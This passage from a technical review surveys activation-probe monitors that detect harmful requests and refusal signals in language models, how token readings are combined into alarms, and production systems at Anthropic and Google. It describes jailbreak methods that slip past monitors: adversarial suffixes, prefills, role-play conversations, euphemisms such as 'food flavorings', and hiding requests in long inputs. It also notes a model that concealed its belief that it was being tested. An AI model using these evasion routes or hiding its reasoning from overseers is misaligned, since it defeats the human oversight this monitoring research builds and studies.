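Averaging over tokens therefore explains much of the conflict. Harm is readable on ordinary generated tokens, but a reading from any one of them is noisy. The header may work well because a single token there gives a cleaner reading. It is still unclear which approach is better, because Zhang and colleagues did not test an averaged reading and Guan and colleagues did not insert a header.

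A monitor can also make mistakes because of how it combines scores across tokens. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes that take the highest score over all tokens often react to isolated keywords in harmless conversations. Requiring several stretches of text to support the same conclusion improved detection at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Signals that remain earlier in the prompt

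A monitor that reads only the last prompt token can miss a harm signal that was clear a few words earlier. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for where in a prompt refusal originates. They paired harmful prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" with harmless ones such as "How to make a cake?", copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, and checked whether the model then refused to help with the cake.

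Copying even the early-layer activations for "bomb" caused refusals. At the next token, the question mark, copying the early layers had almost no effect, but copying the middle layers had the strongest effect of any position. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Hu and colleagues call this pattern the Refusal Trajectory. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying three layers at the token after the harmful word caused refusals more than 60% of the time, compared with about 30% at the last token.

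These figures measure influence rather than the strength of a reading. An activation near the middle of a prompt can affect more later tokens than one at the end. The advantage also disappeared when the researchers copied six tokens at a time, although the prompts were so short that the last six tokens often included the ones just after the harmful word. Copying "bomb" into a cake recipe presumably makes the model represent a request for a bomb, so part of this trajectory is better described as a harm signal than a refusal signal.

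Later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so an adversarial suffix can change whether the model refuses but not the activations on the harmful request before it. A prefill and the model's own later output can't change those activations either.

Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO to use these earlier activations. It arranges the activations from a band of middle layers in a grid, with one axis for layers and the other for prompt tokens. Small filters, each covering three layers and either two, three or five tokens, scan the grid for patterns that indicate a harmful request. SALO passes the strongest response from each filter to a linear classifier. The researchers trained it on about 5,500 prompts, with jailbreaks removed.

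The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each method detects on Llama-3.1-8B when the method's threshold gives a 10% false positive rate on XSTest. AutoDAN is an attack that searches for fluent jailbreak prompts.

| Method | Plain requests | GCG suffix | Prefill | AutoDAN | AUC on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction at the last token | 13.3% | 0.4% | 16.9% | 18.0% | 0.902 |
| Direction averaged over all tokens | 31.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.488 |
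| Linear probe | 93.4% | 64.2% | 87.3% | 98.8% | 0.949 |
| SALO | 98.3% | 85.4% | 98.8% | 100% | 0.948 |

The direction at the last token detected so few plain requests in Llama that its failure on GCG is weak evidence about the attack's effect. Qwen2.5-7B is a better comparison, because the same kind of reading detected 50.4% of plain requests there but none of the GCG attacks. SALO detected 88.3% of those attacks, so harm was still detectable in that model's prompt even though the suffix had removed it from the last-token reading.

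The direction averaged over the whole prompt performed very well on attacks, but probably because it detected their unusual format rather than harm. It missed most plain harmful requests and did not separate harmful from harmless prompts in XSTest.

When Hu and colleagues replaced the strongest response with an average inside SALO, its detection of AutoDAN fell from 100% to 0%. Averaging helps during an answer because a harmful answer may stay on its subject for hundreds of tokens, but a jailbreak prompt can hide one harmful sentence in a long story. If 10 tokens have a reading of 5 and another 490 have a reading of 0, the average is only 0.1, while a 16-token window around the harmful sentence would average about 3.1.

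SALO depends on the model recognising the harm, so a request in an encoding the model can't decode may produce no signal. In a small test where the attacker also optimised the suffix to evade SALO, detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%. The attacks also became less effective, partly because the suffixes often garbled the request.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found similar misses with probes trained at the last prompt token. The probes detected about 95% of plain harmful requests in three models. When Doda wrapped the same requests in jailbreak templates, detection fell to 72.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, 86.9% in Mistral-7B and 63.6% in OLMo3-7B. Doda could locate the original request inside the template for 279 of the missed prompts, and the same probes scored all 279 requests as harmful when applied to the request's own tokens.

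The probes also gave a high score to at least one token in every harmless XSTest prompt, which makes that result less impressive. A probe trained only on last tokens may be unreliable at other positions. SALO can use a maximum because it was trained with one, so its filters had to learn patterns that rarely occur in harmless prompts.

Doda's second method gives stronger evidence that the information was still there. It fits one statistical model to the sequence of activations in harmful prompts and another to the sequence in harmless ones. A new sequence $z_1, \ldots, z_T$ then gets the score

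$$s = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p_{\text{harm}}(z_1, \ldots, z_T)}{p_{\text{benign}}(z_1, \ldots, z_T)}$$

which is positive if the harmful model explains it better. Using the same training data, this recovered between 89.8% and 94.5% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed. It also flagged fewer harmless XSTest prompts, from 6% to 15% compared with 23% to 36%.

### Conversations that reverse a direction

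Choosing a better token does not help if what the direction represents has changed during the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for such changes in directions for factuality and ethics, mainly in Gemma 3 27B.

They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They trained a logistic-regression probe on the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Because the readings always came from the same two words, differences in wording can't explain the changes they found.

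To measure how well the direction separates the answers, they used a margin score:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, $a_i^+$ is the correct answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the incorrect one. If the correct answer scores 3 and the incorrect one scores −2, the question contributes 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it contributes −3. A margin near zero means the direction no longer separates the answers, and a negative margin means the direction has reversed.

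In the first test, a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. Two example questions with false answers followed. The margin shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples, so the probe classified false answers as factual. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way, and both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B.

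A simple explanation is that these directions tracked the answer expected of the model, which is normally the true or ethical one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so the probe had to find a factuality direction that worked with and without the instruction. They did this only for factuality, so the evidence for ethics comes from the opposite-day test alone.

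Next, they replayed conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, a model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions on each conversation's topic, even with the improved direction, but stayed roughly the same for unrelated questions, such as those about basic science.

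The model's own answers changed in much the same way. After either conversation, its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%, but it fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness.

Several further tests suggest that the role the model is playing causes much of the change:

- When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, the direction reversed there too.
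- When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed.
- Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, even when the model appeared to have written them.
- When the model criticised its own earlier claims about chakras, the margin partly recovered.

The change was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and barely visible in the 4B version, so results from small models may understate the problem. *Representations in Motion* (2026) groups these findings with other evidence that models reorganise their representations as the context grows. The role-play explanation fits with work on the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how far a model has moved from its usual persona.

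Conversation history can also change the effect of steering. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token just before the answer that made the model more likely to say "Yes". After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction made the model more likely to say "No". After the consciousness conversation, the direction still worked roughly as intended, so steering that works in one long conversation may fail in another.

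### What happens to harm and refusal over several turns

Refusal directions were not the main focus of these tests, so the results do not show that a refusal direction reverses. They do show that researchers cannot assume a direction keeps its meaning just because it worked on single prompts. They also show that testing a monitor late in a conversation with standard harmful requests could miss a change in its readings on the topic under discussion.

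A short harmless conversation before a harmful request seems to weaken a refusal reading only slightly. *ALTSTEER* (2026) used a refusal reading to decide when to intervene in a model's response. The reading triggered on 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and on 89.5% when a harmless exchange on a related topic came first. But unlike the chakras conversation, that exchange was not an attempt to draw the model into a role.

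Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested three automated attacks designed to obtain harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One attack, Crescendo, starts with innocent questions and gradually approaches the harmful request. At the last token of the attacker's message, harmful conversations generally became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as the turns went on, especially in the middle and late layers, so the attacks did not appear to work by weakening the models' internal signals of harm.

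Part of this increase is expected, because later messages state the harmful goal more openly. But the history also mattered, since readings were generally less accurate when the researchers removed the earlier turns. Directions computed from the final turns of attack conversations also worked better than those computed from single prompts. If the reading falls on a direction computed from single prompts, harm may therefore still be easy to detect in the activations with an updated direction.

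The refusal-related readings were weaker and less consistent across models and attacks. However, Husieva and Alvarez had no direct refusal direction, so they used the difference between successful and failed attacks, which probably differ from each other less than harmful and harmless conversations do. Their results are also correlations, so they can't show whether a change in the refusal signal made the attacks succeed.

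An earlier experiment that Husieva and Alvarez describe appears to show the opposite trend for harm. In five handmade Crescendo attacks on Llama-3-8B, the activations on the model's own response looked more harmless as turns accumulated. But the experiment didn't read activations on the attacker's messages, and it defined "harmless" using single-turn examples. The model could have represented the attacker's goal as harmful while its own answer resembled ordinary harmless text. Distinguishing this from a real loss of the harm signal would require readings from both the attacker's messages and the response, with directions fitted to long conversations.

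## Turning token-by-token readings into an alarm

A monitor that reads every token needs a rule for when to act, because small error rates add up over a long answer. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tokens and stops the answer at the first flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tokens and stops at the first flag would interrupt 63% of harmless 1,000-token answers. If it waits for three flags in a row, the chance of a false alarm at any given token is 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the chance over 1,000 tokens is about one in a million.

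Real errors are not independent. A harmless paragraph about a poisoning in a detective novel could raise the readings for a whole sentence. Suppose the monitor still flags 0.1% of harmless tokens, but half of all flags are immediately followed by another. Flags then come in runs averaging two tokens, so a 1,000-token answer contains an average of 0.5 runs. The chance of at least one false alarm drops from 63% to 39%. However, a quarter of the runs last three tokens or more, so the three-in-a-row rule now raises a false alarm in about 12% of answers.

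Waiting for several flags still helps in this example, but far less than the simple calculation suggests. On real text, it helps less the longer harmless topics keep the readings high. The share of alarms that are justified also depends on how common harmful requests are.

### Ways to combine readings

Most monitors use one of six rules, or a mixture of them, to combine the readings $s_1, \ldots, s_T$:

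- The mean is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$, which gives every token the same weight.
- The maximum is $\max_t s_t$, so a single token decides the outcome.
- An exponential moving average updates one stored number at each token: $e_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}$, starting from $e_0 = 0$. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to recent tokens.
- A sliding-window mean averages only the last $M$ readings.
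- Attention weighting is an average with learned weights, $\frac{\sum_t a_t s_t}{\sum_t a_t}$. The probe computes each weight from the token's activation, usually as $a_t = e^{q \cdot h_t}$, where $q$ is a learned vector.
- A consecutive rule raises an alarm when the last $k$ readings are all at or above the threshold.

The table uses the readings 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. The 4 is a stray high reading on a harmless word, and the three 3s come from a brief harmful passage. The threshold is 2.5, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and both the window and the consecutive rule use three tokens. Each token has the weight $e^{s_t}$, a simple stand-in for learned attention weights. The last column shows the results when another 988 readings of 0 follow. The table gives the highest value reached for the moving average and the window.

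| Rule | Score after 12 tokens | First alarm | Score after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1 | None | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | Token 3 | 4.0 |
| Moving average | 2.7 | Token 9 | 2.7 |
| Sliding-window mean | 3.0 | Token 9 | 3.0 |
| Attention weighting | 3.2 | Token 3 | 0.4 |
| Consecutive readings | Run of 3 | Token 9 | Run of 3 |

The mean dilutes the signal from the harmful passage even in the short series and almost eliminates it in the long one. Attention weighting gives the high readings much more influence, but nearly a thousand small weights together eventually outweigh them. The maximum preserves the signal at any length but triggers the alarm on the wrong token.

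The stray reading doesn't trigger the other three rules. They detect the harmful passage, but only at its last token, after the model has written all of it. They can also raise false alarms or miss harmful passages. A stray reading of 5 would set off the moving average by itself, while a 16-token window containing the three 3s and otherwise zeros would average only 0.6. The series 3, 3, 0, 3, 3 never triggers the consecutive rule because the 0 restarts the count, although the moving average just reaches the threshold at the end.

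The highest window mean in a text is still a maximum. A longer text has more windows, so the monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Brief attacks in very long inputs

The same dilution appears in a large model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the user's input rather than the model's answer, so the results show how to combine readings from different tokens but not how well a monitor can stop an answer partway through.

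The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations. For the long-prompt tests, they placed a short request before, after or between whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
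| Attention weighting | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention-weighted window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

MultiMax was the researchers' first attempt to prevent dilution. It passes each activation through a small neural network to get a vector $y_j$ for token $j$, then computes

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Each of the $H$ learned directions $v_h$, called heads, selects the token that scores highest on it. Harmless tokens can't lower that maximum, but one of them can score high enough to cause a false alarm. A version with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of ordinary long prompts, perhaps because each extra head is another chance for one of hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens to trigger the probe.

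The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Text outside a window has no effect on its average, and a single odd token has less influence than it would if the design used the highest single-token reading. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. That probe missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts.

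The choice of rule also mattered more than luck in training. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points. They compared designs using an error rate that weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. In a typical run, this error ranged from 6.4% for the linear mean to 2.5% for the best design. Picking the best of a design's 100 runs lowered the error by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

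In the paper's main results, one probe had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results do not support the paper's claim that this probe outperformed every language model the researchers used as a classifier. The probes' advantage was their cost, which was less than a ten-thousandth of the language models'.

A cascade combines the probe with a language model. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if it is above an upper one. The language model decides only the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large enough that the ranking could change.

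Better ways of combining tokens helped much less against disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as stories and kept the ones that still led to harmful responses. The chosen probe missed 42.5% of these, the plain attention probe missed 43.4%, and Flash missed 20.7%. The researchers call this test adaptive, but Gemini rewrote each request only once, so an attacker who could keep revising a prompt might do better. They conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their findings nevertheless informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

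### Stopping an answer when the signal persists

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, applied a persistence rule to answers as the model wrote them. They had noticed that a jailbreak prompt often looks harmless at its last token, but that the activations drift towards those of harmful requests once the model starts to answer. Their system works as follows:

1. Before any monitoring, the researchers record activations for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. They pick the eight layers where jailbreaks stand out most, and describe each group at each layer by its centre and its spread.
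2. For each generated token, a program measures how far the activation is from each centre. It subtracts the distance to the harmful centre from the distance to the harmless one, so a positive score means that the activation is closer to the harmful group.
3. The program averages the last eight scores at each layer, leaving out extreme values. It then averages over the layers and feeds the result into a moving average.
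4. If the moving average is at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the program pauses the answer.
5. The monitored model then reads the prompt and the answer so far, and judges whether they are safe. If it judges them unsafe, the program ends the answer. Otherwise, it resets the score and lets the model carry on.

The distance in the second step accounts for how widely each group is scattered. For an activation $z$ and a group with centre $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records the spread in every direction, the distance is

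$$d = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

In one dimension, this distance is the squared difference from the centre divided by the variance. Suppose the harmless group has its centre at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful group has its centre at 4 with a standard deviation of 2. An activation at 2 is halfway between the centres, but its distance is 4 from the harmless group and only 1 from the harmful one. The score, 4 − 1 = 3, is positive because a value of 2 is more unusual for the tightly packed harmless group.

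The requirement for three tokens in a row is weaker than it sounds, because neighbouring eight-token windows share seven tokens and the moving average makes successive scores even more alike. Most of the protection against stray readings probably comes from the smoothing.

Liu and colleagues tested the system with 12 kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | TrajGuard |
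|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 5% |

The paper summarises this as a 95% defence rate, which includes attacks that would have failed anyway. TrajGuard reduced the number of successful attacks by about 92% compared with no defence. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model that checked only the prompts, reduced average attack success rates to between 7% and 9%. Reading the answer therefore gave a clear improvement for some models but not for Mistral.

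For most attacks, the system stopped the answer after 18 to 33 tokens on average. DeepInception, which uses a fictional template, took about 86 tokens. A service that shows each word immediately would have displayed that text by then.

The second check prevented most of the false alarms that the activation readings alone would have added. On harmless prompts from XSTest and Alpaca, Vicuna's false positive rate rose by 18.4 percentage points with the activation readings alone, compared with 1.0 for the full system. The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate below 1.5%, but this is also an increase over the rate with no defence. On XSTest alone, the rate was 37% with no defence, and TrajGuard added 1.5 points.

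Liu and colleagues also tried running the second check every 40 tokens without reading activations. False positives rose by the same 1.0 points, but the average delay per answer was 750 milliseconds, compared with 190 with the readings. The comparison did not include attack success rates, so it doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the readings and how much from the second check.

The second check can also let attacks through. When the researchers replaced the monitored model's own judgment with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on similar attacks, DeepInception's success rate against Vicuna fell from 16% to 0%. The readings must have triggered the check on the attacks that had previously succeeded, so those attacks probably got through because Vicuna judged its own harmful answers to be safe.

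### A second check on a small share of traffic

Cunningham and colleagues built a similar two-stage system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, aimed at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as Claude writes, using a moving average over tokens. If the score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too. The system then combines their scores:

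$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the second classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25. The second classifier can therefore offset a high probe score, so a false alarm at the first stage usually adds only some computation. This lets the designers set the first threshold low enough to catch most attacks.

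Unlike TrajGuard, the system keeps the probe's score in the final decision. This helps because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on recorded jailbreak attempts, combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers, even though the two classifiers required more compute.

Both stages evaluate the answer together with the request. Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, and attackers found ways past both. Some had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless when it was checked without the request. Others split a harmful request into pieces and hid them in a large file of code.

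The researchers ran the new system on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. A monitor that stopped at the first high reading would need a false alarm rate of about one in two million per token to match the 0.05% rate, assuming 1,000 independent tokens per answer.

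Some of the flagged traffic may have been harmful, so the false positive rate is probably below 0.05%. The researchers' earlier cascade of two separate classifiers flagged 0.036% of traffic but needed about eight times as much computation.

Testers then spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the system, over roughly 198,000 attempts. They looked for a single method that would get the model to answer eight target questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model. The testers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no method that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

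Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, a rate of 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 for the previous system. This difference could be due to chance. At the previous system's rate, testers would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time.

Hours of human testing may also become less informative as attackers automate their search for jailbreaks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met its goal of building an automated jailbreak finder that at least matches all its bug-bounty participants combined. It compared the two on its classifiers for biological weapons.

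### Training a monitor without token labels

A monitor that has to act partway through an answer would ideally learn from examples with a label on every token. Such labels are expensive, and it is often unclear which token makes an answer harmful, so most datasets have labels only for whole responses.

Cunningham and colleagues' weighted loss keeps a probe from learning to flag the harmless openings of harmful answers. If $\bar{z}_t$ is the smoothed score at token $t$, $y$ is the label for the whole exchange, and $\ell$ is the usual logistic-regression loss, the weighted loss is

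$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell(y, \bar{z}_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_j e^{\bar{z}_j}}$$

Suppose a short exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 4. If the exchange is harmful, the plain average of the losses is 2.7, nearly all of it from the two low scores. The weighted loss is only 0.02 because the third token has 99.9% of the weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 4.0, compared with 1.4 for the plain average. The weighted loss therefore penalizes a single confident false alarm heavily, as it should for a monitor that can stop an answer at any token.

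Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, instead made an assumption about where harm occurs. They trained their monitor to treat the first ten tokens of every response as harmless, and to give the last ten the label of the whole response. For the tokens in between, training adds a penalty based on how the harm score $s_t$ changes:

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \Big(\lambda_1\,|s_t - s_{t-1}| + \lambda_2 \max(0,\; s_{t-1} - s_t)\Big)$$

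The first term penalises every change and the second adds an extra penalty for falls, so a single rise is the way to get from harmless to harmful with the lowest penalty. The series 0, 0, 3, 3 contains one change of 3, while 0, 3, 0, 3 contains three, one of them a fall. In the paper's formula, the second term has the opposite sign and would penalise rises, but the description makes clear that the researchers meant falls.

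The monitor is a small network that reads the model's activations and keeps a memory from one token to the next. One learned gate controls how quickly new evidence replaces the memory, and another controls how much of the memory the network uses to interpret a new token. The monitor stops the answer as soon as any token scores as harmful, so it applies a maximum rule to scores that can also depend on earlier tokens.

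Li and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if the monitor catches most harmful responses and most of its alarms are correct. They scored each monitor twice, first using only its prediction at the last token, then treating a response as flagged if the monitor raised an alarm at any token. The table gives results on responses to prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset.

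| Monitor | Last token decides | Any token can stop the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, ordinary training | 0.843 | 0.509 |
| Memory, new training | 0.846 | 0.833 |

A monitor with ordinary training judged finished responses well but did badly when any single token could trigger an alarm. The new training almost closed this gap. On another dataset, S-Eval, even ordinary training produced no such gap.

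Kelp's assumption fits most answers, which start with an introduction and become specific later. It fits prefill attacks less well, because those answers can be harmful from the first token. The F1 score also does not measure timing, so an alarm raised after the model has written an entire dangerous recipe counts as much as one raised at the first ingredient.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, avoided training on token labels by using sparse features. They did not read the monitored model. They took a separate safety model, Qwen3Guard-8B, which judges complete texts, and looked for features inside it that respond to harm. For each feature, they recorded its highest value anywhere in each example, so a label for the whole example was enough. They then scored feature $j$ by

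$$c_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those highest values in each group. A feature that averages 6 on unsafe examples and 1 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 3 and 2, scores 1. The researchers typically kept the 32 highest-scoring features. While another model writes, the safety model reads each new token, and a program multiplies each feature's activity by its score $c_j$ and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold at a single token, it stops the answer.

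NExT-Guard's average F1 on three sets of model responses was 84.3 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for the best rival that also checks text as it is generated. Almost all of this lead came from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the rival scored 63.7. On BeaverTails, NExT-Guard scored 81.2, below both that rival and Kelp.

Fang and colleagues also tested timing, which an F1 score doesn't measure. Annotators marked the first clearly harmful token in 300 responses, and the researchers compared those positions with where each monitor stopped the response. NExT-Guard's stopping points were distributed much like the human marks. Two monitors trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard's streaming version and SCM, tended to stop too early, which the researchers attribute to their relying on isolated keywords.

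Token labels therefore don't guarantee good timing. But the test used responses in which the harmful part was easy to locate, and it compared overall distributions, which can match even if a monitor stops some answers too early and others too late. The average number of tokens between the human mark and the stop in the same response would be a better measure.

The three methods also differ in how much computation they add. Cunningham and colleagues' probe and Kelp reuse activations the monitored model has already computed, and Kelp adds less than half a millisecond per token. NExT-Guard needs a second model with 8 billion parameters to process all the text, but a service can use it without access to the monitored model's activations.

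### Monitors in production

Anthropic's interpretability team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. One reason is that models' written reasoning may reveal less than it used to (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

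*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to read activations without choosing a direction first. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

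A description can reveal something nobody thought to look for, unlike a direction, which measures only what its designers chose. But describing every token would take far more compute than a dot product, because each of the two language models starts as a copy of the monitored one. A monitor would also still need a rule for deciding which descriptions should raise an alarm.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, already in production at Anthropic, that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation after each response instead of raising alarms token by token. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Because it makes one judgment per response, false alarms do not build up over hundreds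 of tokens, but the judgment comes too late to stop the response. A 1% rate would be high for automatic refusals, but the assessment includes a priority score for human review, so a flag need not interrupt the user. Since June 2026, the system has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

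## Whether a weakening signal predicts harmful output

A falling refusal signal is a useful warning only if four things are true:

1. The signal tracks whether the model is disposed to refuse.
2. It falls before the harmful text appears.
3. It falls more often, or further, in harmful responses than in harmless ones.
4. The fall adds information that the current level doesn't already give.

There is good evidence that the signal is connected to refusal, mixed evidence about when it weakens, and very little evidence about whether the weakening itself predicts harmful output.

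### Whether the signal tracks refusal

Arditi and colleagues' interventions are the best evidence here, since erasing a refusal direction reduces refusals and adding it causes them. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked at which parts of a model produce the signal. They converted the residual stream into scores $z$ for possible next tokens and compared a set of refusal words $R$ with a set of compliance words $C$:

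$$E = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c}$$

The change in $E$ across a layer's attention part or MLP measures how much refusal that part writes into the stream. In all 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model's MLPs wrote more refusal on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, than the base model's did. Tuning did not make harm itself easier to read, so safety training seems mainly to strengthen the step from recognising harm to refusing.

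A model can comply with a harmful request even when its refusal signal is strong. Chua and colleagues measured this signal on successful PAIR attacks, which rewrite the request. In Llama-3.1-8B, the signal was high at the end of these prompts, yet the model complied.

### Whether it falls before the harm

In some attacks, the refusal signal is already low before the model starts generating text, so it can't fall much during the output. Chua and colleagues found that it was low by the end of successful DAN prompts, which give the model a persona, as it was for CodeAttack.

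The refusal signal then rose while the model was writing some of the harmful answers. DAN and PAIR both produced strong harm and refusal readings at the response tokens. These readings come from the token where each signal peaked, so they don't show that the refusal signal lasted. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signal rises after the prompt has committed the model to answering.

In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 reasoning models, Weng and colleagues measured how much the MLPs supported words such as "sorry". This support was low a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning trace. The median then jumped to 16.8 at the start of the answer, compared with 13.9 when reasoning was turned off. A low value in the middle of a trace is therefore normal for these models, even on harmful requests. The choice of measure may explain why Yin and colleagues saw a climbing refusal score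 instead, since words such as "sorry" are unlikely to come next in the middle of a trace anyway.

A rising harm signal looks somewhat more like a warning. Liu and colleagues found that activations drifted towards harmful ones during jailbroken answers. On average, Llama-2-7B took more than 37 tokens to cross the threshold, whereas Vicuna-7B crossed it almost immediately. But they attribute the drift to the model writing concrete, usable steps, so the signal may rise along with the harmful text rather than ahead of it.

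### Whether it falls more in harmful responses

The clearest evidence that a weakening refusal signal predicts harmful output comes from diffusion language models, where refusal words stayed probable for longer in safe answers. No one seems to have published measurements of how a refusal signal declines over long harmless responses in ordinary chat models. This gap is serious because most of the text a monitor checks would be harmless.

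Comparisons on harmless text are limited. On harmless requests, Yang and colleagues saw the refusal reading drop at the first generated token in R1-8B but stay fairly steady in R1-7B. Liu and colleagues' average score for harmless answers stayed in the harmless region, but that score measures harm rather than refusal, and an average can hide large falls in individual answers.

*TRACE* (2026) sorted safe responses by length into five equal groups and compared its own detector with Kelp. On S-Eval, most of the false positives from both detectors were in the longest group, a pattern that the overall false positive rate would not show.

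A monitor that measures the fall from the highest reading so far would have the same problem, even if the signal had no trend. Suppose the readings are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of 10 readings is about 1.5 above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2 above. An ordinary reading at the end of a long response would therefore look like a large decline.

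### Whether the fall adds anything to the level

If $s_t$ is the current reading and $d_t$ is its fall from the highest reading so far, then $s_t + d_t$ is that peak. Adding $d_t$ to a monitor that already uses $s_t$ therefore adds only information about the peak. This helps predict harm only if responses with the same current reading but different peaks are likely to differ in harmfulness.

A high peak in the signal could be associated with more harmful answers or fewer, depending on the requests. When traffic includes both harmful and harmless requests, a high peak may indicate a harmful one, which is more likely to get a harmful answer. If all the requests are harmful, a high peak may instead indicate that the model refused, so a harmful answer is less likely. If the peak only indicates that the request was harmful, checking the prompt could provide the same information before the answer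 starts.

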